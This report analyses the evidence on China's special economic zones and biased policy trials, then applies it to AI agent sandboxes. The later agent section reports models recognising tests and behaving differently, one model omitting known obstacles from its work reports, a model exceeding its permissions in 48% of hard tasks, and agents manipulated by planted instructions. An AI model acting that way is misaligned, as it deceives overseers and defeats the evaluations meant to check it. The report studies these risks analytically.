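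Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, studied a later and much larger wave of zones. Provinces set up 663 in 2006, about half of them away from the coast. Lu and colleagues matched the zones' boundaries to the addresses of more than three million manufacturing firms in the 2004 and 2008 economic censuses. They compared villages inside the new zones with villages outside, then repeated the comparison close to the zones' boundaries, much as Gu and colleagues did at Shenzhen's old fence.

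After two years the zones had, relative to areas without one:

- 58 per cent more capital
- 49 per cent more output
- 35 per cent more jobs
- 29 per cent more firms

Wages rose by 2.9 per cent over the same two years, and productivity by 1.5 per cent within one year. Almost all of the growth came from firms opening and closing. Firms that were already there changed very little, so the zones worked mainly by attracting factories. Alder and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole cities, with most of the gain coming from investment in buildings and machines. Their productivity estimate for inland cities was positive but not statistically significant.

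### How much of the growth came from elsewhere?

If zones mostly attract factories, it matters where those factories would otherwise have gone. Suppose ten identical cities each receive ten new factories a year. One becomes a zone and now receives 22. Of the 12 extra factories, nine would have gone to the other cities, one to each, and three are new to the country. A difference-in-differences study would compare the zone's gain of 12 with the loss of one in each other city and report an effect of 13, although the country has gained only three.

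All three studies looked for this kind of displacement. Wang concluded that foreign investment had not merely moved from one Chinese location to another. Lu and colleagues measured activity in rings at increasing distances from each zone and found only limited effects on the surrounding area. Alder and colleagues found that output also rose in the rest of the prefecture (the city's surrounding towns and countryside).

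These checks are best at detecting losses close to a zone. In the ten-city example, each losing city has only one factory fewer and may be hundreds of kilometres away, so its loss would be hard to tell from an ordinary bad year. Alder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out losses in other prefectures.

Lu and colleagues estimate that the new zones produced $22.60 billion in profits, wages and rents over three years, while the government gave up $6.98 billion in tax, for a net gain of $15.62 billion. About 69 per cent of the benefits would have to be displaced from elsewhere to erase that gain. This is a wide margin, but it would be narrower if the costs included the cheap land and favourable treatment by banks that zone firms often received.

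### Shantou had similar rules and weaker results

Shantou, a port in the east of Guangdong province, got its zone under the same 1980 regulations as Shenzhen. The government chose it partly because many families in Hong Kong and South-East Asia had their roots there and might invest.

Forty years later, in 2020, Shenzhen produced roughly 158,000 yuan per resident, while Shantou produced about 50,000, well below the national average of about 72,000.

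Shantou does not show that the rules were useless, since it might have been poorer still without them. It does show that they were not enough to produce a Shenzhen. The cities differed in several other ways:

- **Location.** Shenzhen was next to Hong Kong, whose manufacturers were looking for cheap land and labour a short drive away. Shantou is about 300 kilometres further up the coast.
- **Size.** Shantou's zone began with 1.6 square kilometres, about half a per cent of the area of Shenzhen's.
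- **Reputation.** Around 2000, investigators uncovered large-scale fraud involving export tax refunds in the Shantou area, which made firms elsewhere wary of trading with it.

Shenzhen may also have drawn people and capital away from Shantou. If it did, the gap between the two cities overstates how much better the rules worked in Shenzhen. Still, a planner in 1984 would have learned more from Shantou than from Shenzhen about how zone rules would affect an ordinary Chinese port, but the leadership focused mostly on Shenzhen.

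### Where the government ran its trials

Positive site selection means testing a policy in places that were likely to do well anyway. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) measured how common this was across Chinese policymaking. Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned "experimentation points" or "experimental zones", and identified 633 policy trials led by 98 central ministries and commissions. The trials covered subjects from farming to finance and lasted 2.25 years on average. Of the completed trials meant for the whole country, 54.5 per cent became national policy.

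For each trial, Wang and Yang compared output per person in the chosen places and in places not chosen, using figures from the year before the trial began. When a province had picked the counties or cities, they compared those sites only with others in the same province. The test sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of the trials. If the government had picked sites at random, they would have been richer in about 50 per cent.

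Many of these gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The gap was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in about half of the trials, compared with about a tenth expected under random selection. Carbon trading, which began in 2011, was tested in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Chongqing, Shenzhen and the provinces of Guangdong and Hubei.

The percentages come from the 2021 working paper. The abstract of the final article (Wang and Yang 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) keeps all the main conclusions but replaces the earlier abstract's "more than 80%" with "most experiments".

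This selection went against official policy. The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many trials, says that balance is the most important criterion in choosing sites. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to officials whose interests differed from those of the central government:

- **Local leaders wanted promotion.** Taking part in a successful trial went with a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion. Cities joined more trials in years when their leaders had more to gain from one.
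- **Ministers favoured places they knew.** When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8 per cent more trials.

The central government also avoided places with recent protests, which is understandable but makes the test sites less typical.

A more innocent explanation could be that difficult policies need capable local governments, which richer places tend to have. Wang and Yang reject this, arguing that simple trials, run by a single ministry, were slightly more biased than complex ones. However, their text and summary table disagree about which type was more biased, so this part of the argument is weak. Stronger evidence is that the bias was larger when the government had not yet committed to a national timetable, since it had the most to learn from those trials.

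Huang (2026), in *Fixed effects as generated regressors*, uses the same data to suggest that some of the selection may have been deliberate and useful. In 2017 the government tested a more generous crop insurance scheme in 200 counties. Huang studied 168 of them and found that provinces tended to choose counties that specialised in grain. The chosen counties harvested about 774,000 tonnes on average, two and a half times as much as the others. Experienced counties may be better at working out details that others can then copy, such as how to value land or explain the policy to farmers.

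Huang's argument depends on what the government wants to find out. It can learn how to run an insurance scheme well from a county that is unusually good at growing grain, but the results there will probably make the scheme look more worthwhile than it would be in an average county.

### Extra money and good luck

Officials can also make a trial look better by putting more resources into it than they would into an ordinary policy. Wang and Yang sorted county budgets into six broad categories, such as farming and infrastructure, and matched each trial to one category. They checked whether spending in that category rose when the trial began, compared with the county's other categories and with the same category in other counties.

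Counties testing a policy spent almost 5 per cent more in that policy's field, according to the paper's introduction (a later section gives "more than 5%"). The increase was larger where local leaders had better prospects of promotion. When the same policies went national, the counties that then had to adopt them did not spend more. The trials had therefore tested the policies together with extra spending that was missing from the national rollout.

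A well-informed central government could allow for this, so Wang and Yang tested whether it did. They needed events that would improve a test site's results without telling anyone anything about the policy, and they found two:

1. **Windfalls from land.** Counties earn money by converting farmland for building. How much they earn depends partly on how flat the land is and on national interest rates, neither of which has anything to do with, say, a health reform. Wang and Yang estimate that if a test county's land income doubled for these reasons, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national.
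2. **A change of leader.** Sometimes a city got a new party secretary after a trial had begun. If the newcomer had clearly stronger career incentives than the predecessor (by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread), the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

The land estimate may be somewhat too high, because if the calculation used natural logarithms, as is usual, a doubling of income would correspond to about 2 points. Neither effect is large compared with the roughly even chance that a completed trial had anyway. But both should have been zero, and they suggest that the government sometimes credited a policy with results that came from a county's good luck.

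### What happened when the policies went national

Wang and Yang also followed the policies that the government adopted nationally. The average effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller in the rest of the country than in the test sites. On that estimate, a policy that added one percentage point to growth during its trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere.

Part of this drop would have occurred even if the trials had been perfectly fair. The government tends to adopt the policies that did best, and some of those did well by chance. Those policies would usually do less well the second time, just as a student who comes top in one exam usually does a little worse in the next.

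Counties that resembled the test sites gained more from national rollouts, a pattern that luck alone would not explain. Wang and Yang measured how closely each county matched the test sites in income and public finances. For every standard deviation of difference, a county's growth after the national rollout was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower, when average growth was about 8 per cent. They allowed for each county's usual growth rate, so the result does not simply reflect some counties always growing slowly. Since most test sites were well off, national policies that came out of trials tended to favour richer areas.

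They report a similar pattern for places whose leaders had career incentives like those at the test sites. That result is much less secure, because the estimate falls almost to zero once they account for differences between policies.

The choice of trial sites can change how well a reform appears to work. From 2003, provinces began to deal directly with some counties' finances, bypassing the cities in between, and more than 1,100 counties had joined by 2013. The first counties to join were much richer than average, but by 2007 the balance had shifted towards poorer ones. Richer counties grew faster under the reform and poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. If the government had judged the reform on its first two years, it would have seen mostly the gains. It continued the trial in poorer places and ended it in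 2015 without making the reform national, so the trial system could correct an early bias if a trial ran for long enough.

The study covers far more than special economic zones. New trials averaged fewer than ten a year in the 1980s and 1990s and peaked at 76 in 2013, so most of the evidence comes from long after the Shenzhen zone was set up. The main test of site selection also leaves out 39 trials aimed at particular regions, a category in which Wang and Yang include free trade zones at ports such as Shanghai. Their results show how China's government tends to choose and interpret its trials, but not how far it misread its first four zones.

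### What a false success costs

In the earlier example, a reversible trial was worth 3.9 before the zone's own costs, assuming that a zone always shows whether a reform is good.

Now suppose that a share *q* of bad reforms looks good in the trial, because the zone had a favourable location or extra money. The government extends these reforms too and loses 10 each time. Since the reform has a 60 per cent chance of being bad, the expected loss is 0.6 × *q* × 10 = 6*q*, so:

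value of trial = 3.9 − 6*q*

| Share of bad reforms that look good (*q*) | Value of trial | Share of extended reforms that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 51% |
| 0.8 | −0.9 | 45% |

Above *q* = 0.65, the government would do better without a trial. Adding the costs of the zone lowers this limit. With a boundary cost of 1 and a closing cost of 0.5, it falls to about *q* = 0.46.

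These losses depend on the government trusting the result without correcting for bias. If it knew that *q* was 0.8, it would ignore a good result and refuse to extend the reform. It would then lose only an average of 0.1 from the trial itself, plus the cost of the zone. A biased trial does the most damage when the people reading its results don't know how biased it is, so Wang and Yang's finding about lucky shocks matters more than the choice of rich test sites alone.

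Nobody knows the real value of *q* for China. Wang and Yang show that trials exaggerated the benefits of policies, but a policy with exaggerated benefits can still be worth adopting. Exaggeration also does less damage when other places can decline to copy a trial. A county that expects to lose from a reform that began in another county can decline it, but it can't decline a national order. Chen and colleagues found that reforms that began in counties spread largely according to how well they suited local conditions.

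### A zone can be useful even if it is a poor test

Supporters can reply that zones have always had purposes besides testing rules. A zone may persuade doubters, train officials and build up suppliers, and all three are easier in a place that is likely to succeed.

Alder and colleagues write that the first zones' growth strengthened reformers in the Communist Party and softened conservatives' opposition before China opened 14 coastal cities in 1984. If Deng Xiaoping had put the first zone in a remote, typical inland county, the test might have been fairer, but it might also have ended the policy.

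But a zone's success is just as persuasive when a bad reform has a good location. It is less persuasive to people who know how the site was chosen. For example, Chen Wenhong, a critic of Shenzhen, was unimpressed by growth that he attributed to reselling imports.

Wang and Yang used simulations to test whether the choice of sites could be justified if the government also wanted to persuade people with different beliefs or to benefit from the trial itself. Even when the simulated government cared only about its own expected benefit, fewer than 5 per cent of the best designs favoured richer places by more than a small margin, and none favoured them as strongly as the average real trial did.

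Officials in Shenzhen learned to auction land, run a labour market and deal with foreign firms when almost nobody else in China had done so. They could teach others these skills even if Shenzhen's growth rate was atypical. A similar official in Shantou, a less successful zone, might have learned nearly as much.

Factories that cluster together can share suppliers and skilled workers. The small rise in productivity and wages that Lu and colleagues found suggests that this happened in the later zones too. The benefit can last long after the special rules end, and firms elsewhere in the country can buy from the cluster even if their own region never has one.

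These benefits are a good reason to build a zone, but a government deciding whether to extend the zone's rules still needs to know what they would do elsewhere. Wang and Yang do not estimate whether China gained from holding trials rather than adopting policies nationally from the start, so their study does not contradict the view that the trials were worthwhile overall.

### Some rules work only while they are exclusive

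Even a perfectly chosen site can mislead if the rule's effect depends on other places not having it. In the ten-city example, nine of the zone's extra factories came from the other cities. If they moved for a lower tax rate, they would have had no reason to move had all ten cities offered it. Only the investment that was new to the country could be repeated elsewhere. The trial would have shown an effect of 13 factories per city, but extending the rate to every city would add at most three per city.

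Besides lower company tax, the zones that Lu and colleagues studied offered other privileges of this kind. Banks gave priority to loan applications from foreign-invested firms, but they could not give priority to every applicant. In Guizhou, a poor inland province, certified high-technology firms could pay as little as 25 to 35 per cent of the normal fee for land. A national discount on land might still encourage some building, but it would no longer give firms a reason to choose Guizhou over other provinces.

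Permissions such as contract hiring stay useful when everyone has them, and some become more useful as they spread. A lease that can be resold, for example, is better security for a loan when banks across the country recognise it.

A duty-free input falls between the two. It helps an exporter even if every other exporter has it, but a trader who resells it at home benefits only while the tariff lasts.

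Wang found smaller benefits in later zones, as one would expect if exclusivity mattered, since each new zone had more rivals offering the same terms. But the government had also used up many of the best locations by then, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

To separate the effects of the permissions from those of the tax cut, a government could give some zones only the permissions and others both. China's early zones were not designed this way. Wang and Yang note that such zones tried out whole packages of policies instead of one at a time. Shenzhen's special rules came within a few years of one another, so Beijing could not tell from the city's growth which of them an inland city needed.

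## Would a successful AI agent sandbox be opened on purpose?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act for a person or firm, such as by finding a supplier, negotiating and paying. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by seven researchers affiliated with Google DeepMind, considers what may happen when such agents trade mostly with one another. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents do this. An agent sandbox has a boundary with the human economy, and the boundary's permeability is how much events on one side can affect the other.

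Tomašev and colleagues draw their parallels from high-speed share trading and local community currencies. They do not compare agent sandboxes with special economic zones, so the comparison below is this report's inference from the zones' history.

### Where an agent sandbox comes from, and what crosses its boundary

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent sandboxes by permeability and by origin, which is whether somebody builds one intentionally or it emerges as more people use agents. The table gives an example of each combination.

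| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A simulation in which agents trade invented goods | A supervised pilot in which agents trade real goods |
| Emergent | Agents that deal only with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that buy and sell in the ordinary economy as their use spreads |

In the last case there is hardly a sandbox, and the researchers think current trends lead there. They worry that a crisis among agents could spread to the human economy too fast for people to stop it. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden share-price collapse generally linked to automated trading.

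They do not want to seal the sandbox completely either, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". An agent that books holidays must eventually pay a real hotel. They suggest giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money, much as China had special foreign exchange rules for its zones. Like Hainan's customs regime, this would be a partial opening with controls on what crosses the boundary.

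The proposed pilots come closest to a zone used as a trial. Firms, researchers and regulators would run small agent economies under supervision, for example to manage a campus energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. They would use the results to improve the rules before any wider rollout.

"Opening" a sandbox can also mean different things. An operator can admit more users to its market without changing anything outside it. Extension would mean applying the sandbox's rules to the human economy, for example by letting agents sign contracts everywhere on the pilot's terms.

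### A simulated market and a real one

Microsoft researchers built an agent market with no real trade. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had some agents shop for customers while others sold for Mexican restaurants or contractors. All the customers, businesses and prices were synthetic, and the larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase worked like this:

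1. The customer's agent received a request, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the average price of the food.
2. It searched the market and got back a list of businesses with descriptions.
3. It sent messages to some of them to ask about prices and amenities.
4. The businesses' agents replied with proposed orders.
5. The customer's agent accepted a proposal and paid.

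The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price, so if flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22 to the customer. An agent that buys it for $10 gains $12, but one that pays $10 at a restaurant without live music loses $10.

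GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the highest possible total benefit when given the three best-matching businesses. With an ordinary search, lengthening the list from three businesses to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, so a seller could gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better deal. Some models were easy to manipulate with false claims or planted instructions in a business's description, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

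Developers have since released much stronger models, so these rates probably do not describe current agents. The effect of scale is more relevant to zones, because a small trial of this market would have made a large one look better than it was. Microsoft released the code, so anyone can set up another such market, which in the terms used for zones is closer to replication than to extension.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings. In December 2025 the AI company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents running on Claude then negotiated for a week in the company's messaging system without asking the employees to approve anything.

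Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and didn't tell the employees taking part which was real until afterwards. In the real one, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods. The other three were impermeable because no deal made in them took effect.

In two of those copies, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

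Participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. An operator that judged a pilot by user satisfaction could therefore miss that some users were losing money.

In Anthropic's experiment, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service. But they were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and they were trading with colleagues using the company's money. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were self-selected and that the market was not especially competitive. China's policy trials had similar biases, since they took place in richer areas and received extra spending. Anthropic published its results in April 2026 without announcing a public version.

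### Who could decide to open it?

China's State Council could extend a zone rule to the whole country or abolish Shenzhen's fence. The owner of an agent market has similar power over that market, but not over rival markets. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, meaning that it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it.

Suppose ten firms each run a closed agent market. Each could earn $3 million by connecting its market to ordinary shops and banks, but each connection would also add $10 million to the expected cost of a crisis, which the ten firms would share equally. These figures are invented.

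A firm that connects gains $3 million and bears $1 million of the added cost, so connecting leaves it $2 million better off whatever the others do. If all ten connect, each gains $3 million but bears $10 million, leaving it $7 million worse off than if all had stayed closed. Each firm connects deliberately, but nobody has decided that the agent economy as a whole is ready to open.

Chinese provinces also competed for special terms, but they needed Beijing's approval for a zone, and Chen Yun could argue for refusing them all. Companies are already building the connections for agents. Bansal and colleagues note that Google worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment system for agents.

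A government could play the role for AI agents that Beijing played for the zones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law might ban transactions with unregistered agents. But the second line, which separates a zone from the rest of its country, lies inside one country, while agents can trade across borders, so several governments might have to agree on the rules.

### What would create the price gap?

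The price gap around a zone comes mostly from tariffs, which a government can cut. The gap around an agent sandbox could also come from agents doing the work more cheaply than people.

Suppose a human-run firm charges $40 to review a contract, and agents in a sandbox do the same job for $5. Outside the sandbox, the law requires a qualified person to check the agents' work, which adds $20 and brings the price of their review to $25. Of the $35 difference between the sandbox and the human-run firm, $20 comes from the sandbox's exemption from that rule and $15 from cheaper work.

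If the government extended the sandbox's rules, agents could offer the $5 review everywhere. Customers would save money, but the human-run firm would have to cut its price by seven-eighths, use agents itself or close. China's protected manufacturers faced a similar threat from lower tariffs.

Tomašev and colleagues think the loss of human jobs may be the greatest challenge of a permeable sandbox. Fernandez and Rodrik showed that people may oppose a trade reform that would help most of them if they cannot tell who will lose. Opening a sandbox could meet the same opposition, and a successful pilot could even strengthen it by showing how much work agents can do.

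A special currency would create another gap. If users received free agent credits for computing time that others had to buy with dollars, some would want to sell their credits. The operator would then need to police this trading, as China had to do when local authorities traded scarce dollars in 1984.

### Could anyone reverse the opening?

A trial is worth more if the government can end it easily. Software seems well suited to this, because an operator can switch off a software market much faster than a city can take down a fence. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic monitors that could freeze a faulty agent or hold a suspicious transaction, while people review the hardest cases.

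But switching off the market does not undo its effects outside. A company that has dismissed its purchasing staff and sold through agents for two years cannot quickly rebuild its purchasing department. The Dominican Republic had a similar problem with its zones, because ending the tax exemption could hurt the many workers who depended on them.

An agent sandbox would be easiest to close at the start, when its operator knows least about the results. By the time a large market has produced good evidence, many more people may depend on the sandbox.

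### Would agents behave the same way outside?

Chinese counties spent more when running a policy trial, which made the policy look better than it was. An agent sandbox could mislead in a similar way if the agents can tell they are in a test.

Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when its developers were testing it. The same model best resisted manipulation in Microsoft's simulated market. It may have had better judgement than the other models, or been more cautious because the market looked artificial. The payment figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

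OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its latest models, on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It did about as well as the older model on most tests of whether it acts as its developers intend, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

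Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, thinks we can safely assume that future Astra models will always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That claim goes further than the finding, which is an increase from one model to the next.

A worked example shows how this could distort a trial. Suppose a model breaks a market's rules in 5 per cent of trades that it believes are real, and never does so when it recognises a test:

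| Share of tests the model recognises | Failures seen in tests | Failures in real trades |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 2% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

In a bad case with invented numbers, a version that recognises 90 per cent of tests looks four times as safe as one that recognises 60 per cent, although both behave the same way in real trades. But a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere.

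OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside its scenario. The company notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself. It also warns that a model may stop putting this reasoning into words, and testers could then see fewer signs of it even if the problem remained.

OpenAI has been careful not to claim too much from its good results. According to the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, one test gave models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after first publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

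More realistic tests may help. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests taken from actual use. The operator of an agent market could go further and run real and simulated trades side by side, as Anthropic did, to see whether agents behave differently when the trades are real. If they did, the operator would know not to rely on the simulation.

Agents also differ from counties because thousands of them may run on the same model. If that model detects the test, it could distort nearly all of their results at once, whereas a county that games a trial distorts only its own result.

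### Do developers hold back systems that work?

Model releases give some evidence of what AI companies do with valuable systems they control. This evidence is indirect because an agent sandbox is a market, and opening one is a different decision from releasing a model.

Some recent AI models were released to a small group first. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, OpenAI said that the US government had asked it to start by giving the models only to a few trusted partners. It planned to make them generally available within weeks, and published the full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) 13 days later. GPT-6 Astra also went to a limited set of organisations first, with paying users due to get it over the following days. Both openings were deliberate, and a government influenced the pace of one. But a two-week preview allows far less time for learning than the three-year trial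 in the Shanghai free trade zone.

OpenAI has also released a model whose abilities it considers risky. In a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card quoted by Mowshowitz, the company determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and offered the model to customers in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer may therefore open a valuable system despite a known risk.

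A company that used its best model only for its own work would create something like an enclave, benefiting from the model without letting competitors do the same. Outsiders can't tell from public releases how often this happens, because they may never hear of a model that a company keeps to itself.

A model can be very useful to a single company, but a market needs both buyers and sellers, and each group has more reason to join when the other is larger. The owner of a successful agent market would therefore usually want to let more people in.

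### Reasons to expect a deliberate opening, and reasons to doubt it

The best reason to expect a successful sandbox to grow is that its owner wants more users. Nearly half the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for an agent. A sandbox also has little value if its results never reach anyone beyond it, so its operator will probably plan some connection to the outside from the start. Governments may want to use pilots as Beijing used the Shanghai zone, to work out rules before applying them more widely.

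However, an owner can welcome new users and still resist extension. Suppose a company takes a 5 per cent fee on $1 billion of trades between agents, earning $50 million. Open technical standards would let agents trade across all platforms. Trade on the company's platform might triple to $3 billion, but competition might cut its fee to 1 per cent, leaving it with $30 million. Users would be better off, but the company would have a reason to oppose the change. Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards partly to prevent such "walled gardens".

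The decision to open a sandbox may also come too late to matter, if firms connect their agents to ordinary shops and banks before any pilot has finished. A regulator could then only add controls to an economy already exposed to agents, which is harder than relaxing controls around a closed one. China could take its time over Shenzhen because the rest of the country still had its tariffs and state plan.

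Operators seem likely to deliberately open working agent markets to more customers. It seems much less likely that anyone will extend a sandbox's rules to the wider economy because a trial went well, unless a government takes charge. The gradual, uncoordinated opening that Tomašev and colleagues expect could easily come first.

### What to watch for

Several observations would help to show which of these is happening:

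| What to observe | Sign of deliberate opening | Sign of drift or an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New connections follow published trial results | New connections come before the results |
| Standards | The operator sets an end date and pass marks in advance | The operator sets none, or changes them afterwards |
| Response to a bad result | The operator reduces access | Access keeps growing |
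| Response to a good result | The rules also come to apply outside the operator's market | Only the operator's own customers benefit |
| Systems held back for safety | The developer releases them once they pass | The developer keeps them for itself after they pass |

An operator's response to a bad result is probably the best evidence of whether it was running a genuine trial. Companies will often expand a product that does well, whether or not they were testing it. An operator that gives up revenue because its agents treated some customers badly has shown that the outcome wasn't decided in advance.

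Outsiders would also need to know how much was already crossing the boundary. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems, some of which run agents in software sandboxes that limit what they can do on a computer. Many systems showed users that a sandbox was in place but not whether it was working, for example whether anyone had detected leakage. The paper recommends that regulators prioritise disclosure of this information, because developers have little incentive to show it voluntarily. Operators of agent markets could likewise publish figures on unauthorised transactions, which would make it easier to tell a planned opening from a boundary that had already failed.
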